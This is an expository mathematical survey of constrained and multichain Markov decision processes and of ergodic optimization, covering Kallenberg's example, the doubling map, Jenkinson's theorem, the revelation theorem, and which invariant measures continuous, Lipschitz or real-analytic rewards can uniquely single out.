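Under Kallenberg's clock policy, the agent goes from state 1 to state 2. It leaves state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and never leaves it after that. The long-run frequency of state 2 is therefore 7/16 + (1/9)(9/16) = 1/2. Applying the three rules to Kallenberg's solution gives a different policy with the same frequencies. Under this policy, the agent goes from state 1 to state 3. On arriving in state 3, it settles there with probability 8/13 and otherwise goes to state 2. It reaches state 3 with probability 9/16 + 1/4 = 13/16, so it settles there with probability 1/2.

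No reward alone singles out this target, because X(β) is a segment on which state 2's share runs from 3/16 to 1, and the target lies between the endpoints. Kallenberg obtains the target by rewarding time in state 2 while capping that state's share at one half, which shortens the segment and makes the target an endpoint.

*On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that a cap on expected frequencies in a multichain MDP can make the unique optimal policy violate Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal policy should be optimal from whatever state the agent reaches. In Kallenberg's example, an agent that re-solved the capped problem from state 3 would leave that state with probability 1/2, while the clock policy leaves with probability 1/9.

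The gap between 7/16 and 1 also shows that stationary policies may fail to approximate an expected distribution. Brázdil and colleagues found the same problem when there are several average rewards, and corrected an earlier paper that had claimed otherwise. They prove that finite memory is enough for expected averages. If the averages must instead hold within individual runs with a required probability, an exact solution may need infinite memory, but randomized stationary policies can come arbitrarily close.

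Krass and Vrieze also show that a stationary policy is always enough if we add certain states and actions to the MDP. For the three rules above, we can add a second copy of each state and have the agent move to the copies when it settles. The current state then shows whether the agent has settled.

Without such additions, converting (x,y) into a stationary policy can fail even when a suitable stationary policy exists. If the cap in Kallenberg's example is 1/4 instead of 1/2, the usual conversion gives a policy that spends only 3/16 of its time in state 2. Another stationary policy, which goes from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1/4, spends the full 1/4 of its time there. Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, avoid such failures by searching only classes of stationary policies whose members correspond one to one with solutions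 of their linear programmes.

### Checking which case applies

The unichain condition guarantees that the starting state doesn't matter, but Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proves that deciding whether the condition fails is NP-complete. A policy with two recurrent classes is easy to verify once found. To show that finding one is hard, Tsitsiklis translates 3-satisfiability, a standard hard problem, into an MDP. The problem is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds.

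The MDP has two states, a and b, plus a "true" state and a "false" state for each variable. From any variable's "true" or "false" state, the agent can return to a or b. At a, a variable or a clause is drawn at random. For a variable, the policy chooses its "true" or "false" state, and for a clause, it chooses a state that matches one of the clause's three conditions. At b, only variables are drawn. Two separate recurrent classes are possible only if a's class uses one state of each variable and b's class uses the other. The states in a's class then assign a value to every variable, and those values satisfy every clause because each clause leads to a state in that class.

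*On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial-time algorithms for checking whether an MDP is unichain if it has a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy, such as state 3 in Kallenberg's two-cycle example, or a state where the agent can stay forever by repeating one action.

The condition that matters for X is whether the MDP is weakly communicating, which is easy to check with standard graph algorithms. Tsitsiklis proves that under this condition the best average reward is the same from every start for all rewards, and that without it the best average depends on the start for a set of rewards with positive volume. One such reward assigns a much higher value to a state that the agent can keep revisiting from one start but can't reach from another than to the remaining states. The unichain condition is still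 useful for problems with caps, where it guarantees an optimal stationary policy. The larger programme requires neither condition, since its x-parts give X(β) in every finite MDP.

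## Which long-run behaviours can a continuous reward single out on a continuous space?

Ergodic optimization, a branch of dynamical systems theory, studies which long-run behaviours maximize the average of a given function. The system consists of a compact metric space X, such as a circle, and a continuous map T from X to itself. The orbit of a point x is the sequence x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on. T determines every step, so the only free choice is the starting point.

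A continuous function f on X takes the place of a reward that depends only on the state, and the invariant measures of T take the place of the state polytope D. The average of f under an invariant measure μ is the integral ∫f dμ, which is linear in μ. Pavez-Molina (2020), in *Ergodic Optimization and Rotation Sets*, proves that the largest average along any orbit equals

β(f) = max ∫f dμ, over all invariant measures μ.

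Some invariant measure always attains this maximum because the set of invariant measures is compact. Compactness here is defined using convergence in which μₙ approaches μ if ∫g dμₙ approaches ∫g dμ for every continuous g.

### The doubling map

The standard example is T(x) = 2x mod 1, on the circle of numbers from 0 to 1 with the ends joined. If we write x in binary, T deletes the first digit after the point. Each starting point therefore corresponds to an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, although some fractions have two expansions. An agent in the stay-or-switch process also produces a sequence of two symbols, one state at a time. Its reward r(s,a) depends only on the current state and the next, which correspond to the first two digits. A continuous f(x) may depend on all the digits, as long as the influence of distant digits shrinks to zero.

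Points with repeating binary digits have periodic orbits. The point 0 stays fixed, 1/3 = 0.0101... alternates with 2/3, and 1/7 = 0.001001... goes to 2/7, then 4/7 and back. Each periodic orbit has an invariant measure that gives its points equal weight. Lebesgue measure (ordinary length) is also invariant, because the points that T sends into an interval make up two intervals of half its length. Under Lebesgue measure the binary digits are independent fair coin flips, so it corresponds to the coin-flip policy.

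Jenkinson discusses the functions cos 2πx and sin 2πx. The cosine is largest at 0, so staying there is optimal. For the sine, the best orbit is that of 1/15, whose binary digits repeat 0001. This orbit visits 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15. The sine averages 0.484 over it, compared with 0.441 over the orbit of 1/7, 0.444 over the orbit of 1/31 and 0 under Lebesgue measure.

Thierry Bousch found the maximizing measure for every function of the form cos 2π(x − θ). Each function has exactly one, and for almost every θ it is supported on a periodic orbit. These measures are all Sturmian, which means that T acts on their supports like a rotation of the circle. The measure on the orbit of 1/5, whose binary digits repeat 0011, is not Sturmian, so no function in this family singles it out.

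Morris (2020) notes in *Prevalent Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimisation* that if K is a closed set that T maps into itself, the function "minus the distance to K" is maximized by exactly the invariant measures on K. If K is a periodic orbit, the function singles out that orbit. The method fails for Lebesgue measure because K would have to be the whole circle, so the function would be zero everywhere.

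### Jenkinson's theorem

The mixture argument from finite MDPs still shows that a unique maximizing measure must be ergodic, meaning it is not a mixture of two other invariant measures. Pavez-Molina proves that this definition is equivalent to the usual one, that every set E with T⁻¹(E) = E has measure 0 or 1. If such a set had measure strictly between 0 and 1, rescaling the parts of μ inside and outside E would give two invariant measures whose mixture is μ.

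Jenkinson proved the converse in 2006, in *Every ergodic measure is uniquely maximizing*. For any continuous map of a compact metric space, every ergodic measure is the only maximizing measure of some continuous function. For the doubling map, some continuous f therefore has a strictly higher average under Lebesgue measure than under any other invariant measure. So a reward on the whole digit sequence can single out fair coin flips, which no reward r(s,a) can do in the stay-or-switch process.

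The theorem does not give a formula for f. Shinoda (2017), in *Ergodic Maximizing Measures of Non-Generic, Yet Dense Continuous Functions*, reports that nobody knew of a concrete continuous function whose only maximizing measure gives positive weight to every open set, as Lebesgue measure does.

Related convexity results came earlier from statistical mechanics, where one maximises the average of f plus an entropy. The measures that maximise this sum are called equilibrium states. In a comment on PIMS's *Problem 44*, Ledrappier credits Israel and Phelps's *Some convexity questions arising in statistical mechanics* (1984) with the result that any face of the set of invariant measures can be a set of equilibrium states. A face is a convex subset that, whenever it contains a mixture of two invariant measures, also contains both measures, so a single ergodic measure is the smallest kind of face.

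### Why ergodic measures are exposed

An extreme point of a convex set need not be exposed, as in the stadium. Jenkinson's proof avoids this problem because the invariant measures form a Choquet simplex, a compact convex set in which every point is a unique mixture of extreme points. A triangle is a simplex, but a square is not, because its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. An invariant measure may be a mixture of infinitely many ergodic ones, but the mixture is still unique.

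Pavez-Molina gives the argument that ergodic measures are exposed. A function on the set of invariant measures is affine if its value at a mixture is the same mixture of its values at the measures being mixed. Let ν be an ergodic measure.

1. For any other invariant measure μ, there is a continuous affine function λ with λ(ν) = 0 and λ(μ) > 0. It may be negative elsewhere.
2. The function max(0,λ) is convex. Above it lies the function that is 0 at ν and equals the maximum of |λ| everywhere else. This upper function is concave because ν is not a mixture of other measures. A theorem of Edwards says that in a simplex a continuous affine function fits between two such functions. Call it ℓ. It is never negative, is zero at ν, and is positive at μ.
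3. Each ℓ is also positive near its own μ. Countably many of these neighbourhoods cover every invariant measure except ν, so a suitably weighted sum L of the corresponding functions is zero at ν and positive everywhere else. Hence −L has its unique maximum at ν.

Step 2 fails at the stadium's corner (1,1), because any affine function that is zero there and non-negative on the rest of the stadium is zero along the whole top edge.

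We still need a continuous function f on X whose integrals equal −L. By a standard approximation result, some continuous f₁ has integrals within 1/2 of −L(μ) for every μ, and some f₂ has integrals within 1/4 of the remaining error. Continuing this way gives a series with the right integrals, but we have to make sure it converges.

To do this, we replace each fₖ by its average over n steps of the orbit, which leaves its integrals unchanged because the measures are invariant. As n grows, the largest value of this average tends to β(fₖ) and the smallest to −β(−fₖ). So if all the integrals of fₖ are smaller than c in absolute value, then for large n the average is also smaller than c in absolute value at every starting point. The integrals of f₂ are at most 3/4, so we can make f₂ smaller than 1 everywhere. In the same way, we can make f₃ smaller than 1/2, f₄ smaller than 1/4, and so on. The sum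 f₁ + f₂ + ... then converges to a continuous function that singles out ν.

### Flat sides and unique mixtures

In a finite MDP, every vertex of the occupancy polytope is exposed because a polytope has finitely many flat sides. This doesn't require each point to be a unique mixture of vertices. In the ten-state process, the polytope has over a million vertices, whereas a simplex of the same dimension has only 91, so most points of the polytope can be written as mixtures of vertices in many ways.

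In a finite-dimensional simplex, every point is a unique mixture of the vertices, so the weight on a vertex v is a well-defined linear function that equals 1 at v and is smaller everywhere else. This proves directly that v is exposed. For the doubling map, however, this weight can be discontinuous. For example, the measure that puts equal probability on the 2ⁿ − 1 points k/(2ⁿ − 1), each of which returns to itself after n steps, approaches Lebesgue measure as n grows. This measure is always a mixture of measures on periodic orbits, so its weight on Lebesgue measure is 0 for every n but 1 in the limit. Edwards's theorem is therefore needed to find a continuous linear function that is maximised only at a given extreme point.

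In many chaotic systems, including the doubling map, every ergodic measure is a limit of other ergodic measures. Shinoda notes that the invariant measures of such systems form the Poulsen simplex, the infinite-dimensional simplex whose extreme points are dense. A continuous reward therefore never gives the best ergodic measure a fixed positive margin over all the others, whereas in a finite MDP a unique best vertex always has one.

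As a result, an arbitrarily small change to f can make a different behaviour optimal. For f(x) = cos 2πx, staying at 0 gives an average of 1, while the periodic orbit whose digits repeat 999 zeros and then a 1 averages about 0.9966. If we lower f by 0.002 at 0 and raise it by 0.002 at the orbit's 1,000 points, staying at 0 averages 0.998 and the orbit averages about 0.9986. The modified f can be continuous but must be extremely steep, because one point of the orbit is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ away from 0.

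### Adding actions

We can bring back choice on a continuous space by letting T(x) be a set of possible next points. Jenkinson, Li and colleagues (2025) develop ergodic optimization for such multi-valued systems in *Ergodic Optimization for Open Expanding Multi-Valued Topological Dynamical Systems*. They call a measure μ invariant if some rule for choosing the next point at random from T(x) keeps the distribution at μ. Such a rule is a stationary policy in an MDP where each action determines the next state.

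The invariant measures still form a compact convex set, so every continuous function has a maximizing measure, and only an extreme point can be the unique maximizer. But there is no general definition of ergodicity for these systems, and the set need not be a simplex. Jenkinson and colleagues give an example with four points in a ring, where each step goes to either neighbour. The extreme points are the four measures that split their weight equally between two neighbouring points. The uniform distribution is a mixture of two of these measures in two ways, because the ring divides into neighbouring pairs in two ways. The set of invariant measures is a square, so its corners are still exposed.

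On an infinite space, the set of long-run behaviours may have neither flat sides nor unique mixtures, and then Jenkinson's theorem can fail. Suppose a hand moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at every step, and the agent chooses which of two lamps is on. The state is the hand's position θ and the lit lamp. Whatever the agent does, the hand spends equal time in arcs of equal length, so a long-run behaviour is determined by a function p(θ), the share of visits to θ with lamp 1 on. The behaviour is an extreme point exactly when p(θ) is 0 or 1 for almost every θ.

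Let h(θ) be the reward for lamp 1 at position θ minus the reward for lamp 2 there. The best choice is lamp 1 where h is positive and lamp 2 where it is negative, and the optimum is unique if h is zero only on a set of length zero.

Suppose the binary digits of θ are divided into blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the target is to turn on lamp 1 if the number of all-zero blocks is even and lamp 2 if it is odd. The expected number of all-zero blocks for a random θ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the number is finite for almost every θ. Every arc, however short, contains a positive length of positions for each lamp, because the number of all-zero blocks can still differ by one between its points.

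If a continuous reward makes this target optimal, h can't be negative where the rule picks lamp 1 or positive where it picks lamp 2, except on a set of length zero. Both kinds of position occur in every arc, so by continuity h is zero everywhere. Every behaviour then has the same average reward, so no continuous reward singles out the target, even though it is an extreme point. A discontinuous reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 otherwise would single it out.

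A continuous reward can still single out a close approximation of the original target. If the rule counts only the first ten blocks, the choice of lamp changes at finitely many points on the circle. Let h be the distance to the nearest of these points, taken as positive where the rule picks lamp 1 and negative where it picks lamp 2. The unique optimum then agrees with the original target at least 99.9% of the time.

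We can also recover exposure by letting the reward depend on the whole path. Jenkinson and colleagues define the orbit space of a multi-valued system as the set of all its two-way infinite paths, with the map that moves each path along by one step. This is an ordinary single-valued system, so its invariant measures form a simplex, and projecting them to the current point gives the invariant measures of the original system. By Jenkinson's theorem, every ergodic measure on the orbit space is the unique optimum of some continuous function of the path, including those on paths that follow the lamp rule. Projecting from paths to points can lose exposure, as projecting from X to D does in the stay-or-switch process.

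### How common is a unique optimum?

In a finite MDP, the rewards with more than one optimal distribution lie on finitely many hyperplanes. The doubling map has uncountably many ergodic measures, so uncountably many pairs of them could tie. Even so, ties are rare in several senses.

Jenkinson states in a survey that uniqueness is residual, meaning that the set of functions with a unique maximizing measure contains the intersection of countably many open dense sets. This holds in the space of all continuous functions and in any topological vector space densely and continuously embedded in it. Morris proved that uniqueness is also prevalent, a probabilistic counterpart of residual. A set of functions is prevalent if a random function can be drawn from a fixed distribution on a compact set so that adding it to any given function gives a member of the prevalent set with probability 1. In finite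 dimensions, this means that the exceptions have zero volume. Neither property implies the other, since a residual set in finite dimensions can have zero volume.

Morris's proof restricts β to a line of functions f + tg. For each invariant measure μ, the average of f + tg is a straight line in t with slope ∫g dμ. At each t, β(f + tg) is the maximum of these lines, so it is convex in t and has a kink wherever two maximizing measures give g different averages. A convex function of one variable has at most countably many kinks, so for almost every t all maximizing measures give g the same average. Repeating the argument for a countable dense list of functions g leaves only one maximizing measure, because any two different measures give different averages for some function in the list.

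For example, let f = 0 and g(x) = cos 2πx on the doubling map. When t > 0, the optimal orbit stays at 0, and β = t. When t < 0, the optimal orbit is that of 1/3, where the cosine is always −1/2, so β = |t|/2. The only kink is at t = 0, where f + tg is zero everywhere and all invariant measures are optimal.

*Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization* (Jenkinson, Li and colleagues, 2025) strengthens both results for separable Banach spaces of functions, such as the space of all continuous functions on X. It shows that every function with more than one maximizing measure lies on one of countably many hypersurfaces. Each hypersurface is the graph, over a hyperplane, of a difference of two Lipschitz convex functions. The proof combines the link between uniqueness and the differentiability of β with Zajíček's theorem on where convex functions fail to be differentiable. If the system has only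 countably many extreme invariant measures, hyperplanes are enough, one for each pair of these measures, as in a finite MDP.

These results also cover multi-valued systems, so they give a partial substitute for Jenkinson's theorem when there are actions. Let C be the closed convex hull of the measures that some continuous function singles out. If an invariant measure μ were outside C, some continuous f would have a higher average under μ than under every member of C, by at least some δ > 0. Since uniqueness is typical, we could change f by less than δ/2 to get a function with a unique maximizing measure. This function would still have a higher average under μ than under every member of C, which is a contradiction because its maximizing measure belongs to C by definition. So C contains every invariant measure. A theorem of Milman then implies that every extreme point of C, like the lamp rule,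 is a limit of measures that can be singled out.

### Ties that are rare but dense

Functions with ties are negligible, but in many systems they still come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, as the rational numbers do to every point on the line. Shinoda proved that if any two ergodic measures can be joined by a continuous path of ergodic measures, then a dense set of continuous functions have uncountably many ergodic maximizing measures. The condition holds whenever the invariant measures form the Poulsen simplex, as they do for the doubling map.

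The proof starts with any continuous function f₀ and a small ε > 0. It follows a path of ergodic measures from a maximizing measure of f₀, stopping while the average of f₀ is still within ε² of its maximum. Spreading weight evenly along this piece of the path gives a mixture μ₀ that is almost optimal for f₀. Shinoda then applies a theorem of Bishop and Phelps, which Israel had used in statistical mechanics in *Convexity in the Theory of Lattice Gases* (1979). The theorem gives a function f that is within ε of f₀ everywhere, and a maximizing measure μ of f that is within ε of μ₀ in total variation.

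Because the invariant measures form a simplex, the distance between μ and μ₀ equals the distance between their decompositions into ergodic measures. The decomposition of μ₀ gives no weight to any countable set, so the nearby decomposition of μ can't be concentrated on one. Almost all the ergodic parts of a maximizing measure are also maximizing, so f has uncountably many ergodic maximizing measures. The uniqueness of this decomposition makes every ergodic measure exposed and also helps show that ties are dense.

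A typical continuous function does not single out Lebesgue measure under the doubling map, although some do. *Ergodic Optimization for Continuous Functions on Non-Markov Shifts* (Shinoda, Takahasi and Yamamoto, 2024) describes earlier results that apply to this map. For a residual set of continuous functions, the only maximizing measure gives positive weight to every nonempty open set but has zero entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable the orbit is per step. Lebesgue measure corresponds to fair coin flips and has entropy log 2, the largest possible value for the doubling map.

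Shinoda and colleagues also study functions near the exceptional ones, for a wide class of systems whose points are sequences of symbols. For the space of all binary sequences, their theorem implies that if a continuous function has a maximizing measure with positive entropy, then arbitrarily close to it there is another function with uncountably many such ergodic measures, each giving positive weight to every open set. This applies to any function that singles out fair coin flips, so an arbitrarily small error in that reward can replace its unique optimum with uncountably many optima.

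## What does requiring a smoother reward rule out?

Some continuous reward singles out fair coin flips under the doubling map, but no Lipschitz reward does. The difference comes from a theorem that most authors call Mañé's lemma and Jenkinson calls the revelation theorem. It concerns expanding maps, which push nearby points apart by at least a fixed factor λ > 1 at every step. For the doubling map, λ = 2. If T is expanding and f is Lipschitz, there is a Lipschitz function h such that

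f(x) + h(x) − h(T(x)) ≤ β(f) for every x,

where β(f) is still the largest average of f under any invariant measure.

The term h(x) − h(T(x)) is a potential correction, or coboundary. Its average under any invariant measure is zero, because h has the same average at one step as at the next. Adding it therefore shifts reward between neighbouring steps without changing any long-run average. With the right h, an invariant measure is maximizing exactly when the corrected function equals β(f) almost everywhere under that measure.

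Jenkinson gives the example f(x) = (2 cos 2πx − 1)(sin 2πx + 1) for the doubling map. This function reaches about 1.18 near x = 0.052, and its optimal orbit is not obvious. But if h(x) = sin 2πx, then

f(x) + sin 2πx − sin 4πx = 2 cos 2πx − 1,

which is at most 1 and equals 1 only at x = 0. So the unique optimum is to stay at 0, with an average of 1.

### Where the proof needs smoothness

The proof takes h(x) to be the largest surplus over β that an orbit can have built up by the time it arrives at x:

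h(x) = sup [f(y) + f(T(y)) + ... + f(Tⁿ⁻¹(y)) − nβ],

over all n ≥ 1 and all y with Tⁿ(y) = x. An orbit that arrives at x with a certain surplus moves on to T(x) with that surplus plus f(x) − β. Therefore h(T(x)) ≥ h(x) + f(x) − β, which is the inequality in the theorem. This step works for any f, but it is useless if h is infinite or discontinuous, and both of these can happen when f is merely continuous.

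To show that h is finite for the doubling map, let L be the Lipschitz constant of f. Any y with Tⁿ(y) = x has the form (x + k)/2ⁿ for some whole number k from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Compare it with p = k/(2ⁿ − 1), which returns to itself after n steps. After j steps the two orbits are at most 2^−(n−j) apart, so their total rewards differ by at most

L(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = L.

The orbit of p is periodic, so its total reward over n steps is at most nβ. The total reward along the orbit of y is therefore at most nβ + L, and h(x) ≤ L.

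The same comparison shows that h is Lipschitz with constant at most L. Each backward orbit from x has a matching one from any other point x', and the distance between them halves with each step back. The total rewards along the two orbits therefore differ by at most L times the distance from x to x'. For a general expanding map, the constant is at most L/(λ − 1).

Jenkinson uses the same definition of h for every expanding map but omits the proof that h is finite. Jenkinson and colleagues supply that proof. It is much longer in general, but on a connected space such as the circle, h is finite everywhere if it is finite at one point. They also extend the theorem to expanding systems with choices, where T(x) is a set of possible next points, provided that T maps open sets to open sets. For these systems, f(x) + h(x) − h(y) ≤ β(f) for every y in T(x).

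### Measures inside the support

Suppose μ is a maximizing measure for a Lipschitz f. The corrected function never exceeds β and its average under μ is β, so it equals β on a set of full μ-measure. Since h is continuous, the points where equality holds form a closed set, which therefore contains the support of μ. Any invariant measure whose support lies inside the support of μ then also has average β, so it is maximizing too. Bousch named this rule the subordination principle.

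If f singles out μ, the support of μ can't carry any other invariant measure, so μ is said to have uniquely ergodic support. Contreras, Lopes and Thieullen (1998) draw the same conclusion in *Maximizing measures for expanding transformations*. This matches the support test for finite MDPs, where a distribution is a vertex exactly when no other achievable distribution has its support inside the same set of state-action pairs.

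Lebesgue measure, which corresponds to fair coin flips, fails this condition. Its support is the whole circle, which also carries other invariant measures, such as the point mass at 0 and the measures on periodic orbits. Any Lipschitz reward that makes Lebesgue measure optimal makes every invariant measure optimal. One such reward is cos 2πx − cos 4πx, which averages zero under every invariant measure.

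The principle also excludes biased coins and every other random process with finite memory. Suppose a process never stops randomising, and the probabilities for its next binary digit depend only on the last m digits. Its support contains every sequence it could produce, including some that repeat a fixed block of digits. Each repeating sequence gives a periodic orbit with its own invariant measure, so no Lipschitz reward singles out the random process.

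### Which measures remain

The condition is also sufficient. Suppose the support K of μ carries no other invariant measure. Then the reward r(x) = −d(x, K), where d(x, K) is the distance from x to K, singles out μ, just as it does for a periodic orbit, and it has Lipschitz constant at most 1. Hence, for an expanding map, some Lipschitz reward singles out an ergodic measure exactly when the measure's support is uniquely ergodic.

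Asking for more derivatives does not shrink this set of measures on the circle. The complement of K consists of open arcs. On an arc from a to b, let

g(x) = exp(−1/(x − a) − 1/(b − x)),

and let g be zero on K. The exponential goes to zero faster than any power at both ends of an arc, and short arcs have very small bumps, so g has derivatives of every order. The reward −g is zero on K and negative elsewhere, so it also singles out μ. In the other direction, the revelation theorem also holds for Hölder functions, whose values at two points differ by at most a constant times some fixed power of the distance. Hölder, Lipschitz and infinitely differentiable rewards therefore single out exactly the same measures.

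A uniquely ergodic support need not be a periodic orbit, and its measure can have positive entropy. Morris, in *Maximizing measures of generic Hölder functions have zero entropy*, and Contreras and colleagues note this and refer to earlier constructions of such sets. One such set can be built as follows.

1. Start with the four words 00, 01, 10 and 11.
2. Write all four in a row, in every possible order. This gives 4! = 24 words of 8 digits.
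3. Write all 24 of these in a row, in every possible order. This gives 24! words of 192 digits, about 6 × 10²³ of them.
4. Continue in the same way, and let K contain the points whose binary expansions use only stretches of digits that occur in these words.

Every word contains each word of the previous stage exactly once. The number of times a given pattern of digits occurs can therefore differ between two words of the same stage only because of occurrences that cross the joins between shorter words. These joins become rarer at each stage, so all the orbits in K have the same long-run frequencies, and K has only one invariant measure.

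The order of the words remains free, however, so some unpredictability is left. The logarithm of the number of words, divided by the word length, is 0.693 at the first stage, then 0.397, 0.285 and 0.280, and it hardly changes after that. The measure on K therefore has entropy of about 0.280, roughly 40% of the entropy of fair coin flips. A reward equal to minus the distance to K is Lipschitz and singles out this measure.

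### How rough the reward must be

Let vⱼ be the largest difference between the values of the reward f at two points at most 2^−j apart. If f singles out fair coin flips, the sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + ... must be infinite, which is a much stronger requirement than being non-Lipschitz. This is because the finiteness proof for the doubling map assumed only that the sum is finite, which also makes h continuous. The sum is finite for every Lipschitz function, since vⱼ is then at most a constant times 2^−j, but it is also finite for rougher functions whose vⱼ shrinks like 1/j².

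Roughness of this kind is not sufficient, as the function f(x) = Σ k⁻² cos(2π2ᵏx), summed over k ≥ 1, shows. Between 0 and 2^−j/3, f drops by more than 1/j, so the sum of the vⱼ is infinite. But under every invariant measure, each cos(2π2ᵏx) has the same average as cos 2πx, so the average of f is π²/6 times the average of cos 2πx. Therefore f singles out staying at 0.

In *A sufficient condition for the subordination principle in ergodic optimization*, Morris assumes only that the surplus is at most some constant B, so that no orbit collects more than nβ + B in n steps. This condition does not involve h. Suppose that the support of ν lies inside the support of μ, but the average reward under ν is less than β. Then some orbit in the support of ν falls at least 3B behind nβ over some n steps, and by continuity every orbit that starts close enough to it falls at least 2B behind over the same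 n steps. A typical orbit of μ keeps entering this neighbourhood. It can regain at most B between these losses, so it falls further behind each time, and the average reward under μ is also less than β.

If a reward singles out fair coin flips, the surplus is therefore unbounded. For any number M, some orbit collects more than nβ + M in some number n of steps, even though no orbit averages more than β in the long run.

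Shinoda and Jenkinson both call it an open problem to find an explicit continuous reward that singles out a measure that gives positive weight to every nonempty open set.

The smoothness we need also depends on how strongly the map expands. The Manneville–Pomeau map, which sends x to x + x^(1+α) mod 1 with α between 0 and 1, barely moves points near 0. According to Jenkinson's survey, Morris proved that for this map every Hölder function with exponent greater than α has the required potential correction, but some with exponent α do not.

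Following an orbit backwards towards 0 shows where the threshold comes from. After n steps, the orbit's distance from 0 is roughly a constant times n^(−1/α), whereas under the doubling map it would be a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. The nth value of f along this orbit can therefore differ from f(0) by about n^(−γ/α), and the sum of these differences is finite only if γ > α.

### Real-analytic rewards

A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, which is a much stronger condition than having derivatives of every order. In *Low complexity of optimizing measures over an expanding circle map*, Gao and Shen (2022) prove that if both the expanding circle map and the reward are real-analytic, then either the reward is a constant plus a potential correction, or all its maximizing measures have zero entropy. In the first case every invariant measure is optimal, so the reward doesn't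 single one out. A real-analytic reward can therefore single out a measure only if that measure has zero entropy as well as uniquely ergodic support. The result solves a problem Jenkinson posed.

The proof compares different pasts that lead to the same point, where a past is a choice of one preimage at every step backwards. The total reward along a past changes as its endpoint moves. Gao and Shen prove that for any two different pasts, this change differs at at least one endpoint, unless the reward is a constant plus a potential correction.

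Let x₀ be a point in the support of a maximizing measure. Suppose that two different pasts both stay in the support for endpoints arbitrarily close to x₀ on its right. At endpoints where the first past stays in the support, its total reward has changed by the same amount as h, and the second's has risen by no more than that. At endpoints where the second stays in the support, the roles are reversed. The difference between the two changes is therefore zero at points to the right of x₀ and arbitrarily close to it. Since the difference is analytic, it must be zero everywhere, which contradicts the result about different pasts.

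So there is at most one such past on each side of x₀. Gao and Shen then use results from dimension theory to deduce that the entropy is zero. The argument fails for the reward −g because an infinitely differentiable function can cross zero infinitely often near a point without being zero everywhere.

Real-analytic rewards still single out every periodic orbit. If the points of the orbit are p₁, ..., pₙ, the reward

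−sin² π(x − p₁) · sin² π(x − p₂) · ... · sin² π(x − pₙ)

is zero on the orbit and negative elsewhere. They also single out some measures on infinite sets. The functions cos 2π(x − θ) are real-analytic, and Bousch's theorem gives each of them a unique maximizing measure, which is Sturmian. Under the doubling map, the Sturmian measures are the invariant measures whose support fits into a closed semicircle. The best orbit for sin 2πx runs from 1/15 to 8/15, an arc of length 7/15, so it fits. The orbit of 1/5 does not, since the shortest arc that contains it has length 3/5.

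Jenkinson explains that Bousch's method is to find a potential correction after which the function reaches its maximum only at points inside a semicircle, which forces every maximizing measure to be Sturmian. The doubling map acts on the support of a Sturmian measure like a rotation. For example, it moves each point in the orbit of 1/15 one place round, like a quarter turn. If the rotation is by an irrational fraction of a turn, the support is a Cantor set, an infinite closed set that contains no interval. Each irrational Sturmian measure is optimal for exactly one θ.

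The table below compares five measures for the doubling map. The last three columns show whether some reward of the given kind singles out the measure. Each of the five measures has a continuous reward that singles it out.

| Measure | Entropy | Lipschitz or infinitely differentiable | Real-analytic | cos 2π(x − θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of 1/15 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irrational Sturmian | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
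| Orbit of 1/5 | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reordered words | 0.280 | Yes | No | No |
| Fair coin flips | 0.693 | No | No | No |

The semicircles may have a counterpart in systems with choices. Jenkinson and colleagues add a third branch to the doubling map, so that from any x between 1/4 and 3/4 the agent may also move to 2x − 1/2. They report that the best measures for the cosine family are then supported in intervals of length 1/4. They leave a fuller account for later work.

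### What a typical reward singles out

Under the doubling map, a typical continuous reward (one in a residual set) singles out a measure that has zero entropy and gives positive weight to every open set. No Lipschitz reward can single out such a measure.

A proof in *Ergodic optimization for some dynamical systems beyond uniform hyperbolicity* (Yang and Zhang, 2020) explains this outcome. Let U be any dense set of ergodic measures, f any continuous function and ε a small positive number.

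1. Some measure ν in U has an average within ε of the maximum β(f).
2. A lemma of Brémont gives a function within ε of f and a maximizing measure of that function that overlaps with ν. Because ν is ergodic, this overlap makes ν one of the ergodic parts of the maximizing measure, so ν is maximizing too.
3. Some continuous function singles out ν. Adding a small multiple of it gives a function within 2ε of f that singles out ν.

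Functions that single out a member of U are therefore dense. Yang and Zhang show that when U is also open in a suitable sense, the functions whose maximizing measures belong to U form an open dense set. Combining countably many sets U shows that a typical function's optimum has whatever properties are typical among the ergodic measures. Yang and Zhang credit Karl Sigmund with the result that full support is typical for uniformly hyperbolic systems, a class of strongly chaotic systems that includes the doubling map.

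The periodic orbits are also dense among the ergodic measures of the doubling map. If we take these orbits as U, the same three steps show that every continuous function has another arbitrarily close to it that singles out a periodic orbit. But an arbitrarily small further change can replace that orbit with a measure of full support. Such a change can be very steep, and then it is not small in a Lipschitz norm, which measures steepness as well as size.

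Contreras proved in 2016 that, for every expanding map, the Lipschitz functions with a maximizing measure on a periodic orbit include an open dense set. This settled a case of a conjecture that grew out of numerical experiments by Brian Hunt and Edward Ott. If a Lipschitz function singles out a periodic orbit, subtracting a small multiple of the distance to that orbit gives a function that still singles it out after any sufficiently small Lipschitz change.

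Morris earlier proved that a typical Lipschitz function's optimum has zero entropy, at least for twice continuously differentiable expanding maps of the circle. Suppose f has a unique optimum whose support K is not a periodic orbit. Bressaud and Quas proved that there are periodic orbits of period at most n whose average distance from K shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. By the revelation theorem, the average of f along such an orbit is below β by at most a constant times that distance.

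We next subtract from f a small multiple of the distance to the periodic orbit. This leaves the average over the orbit unchanged. A measure with substantial entropy can't stay close to so few points, so its average falls by more than the periodic orbit's original shortfall. For large n, the periodic orbit therefore has a higher average than every measure whose entropy exceeds a given level.

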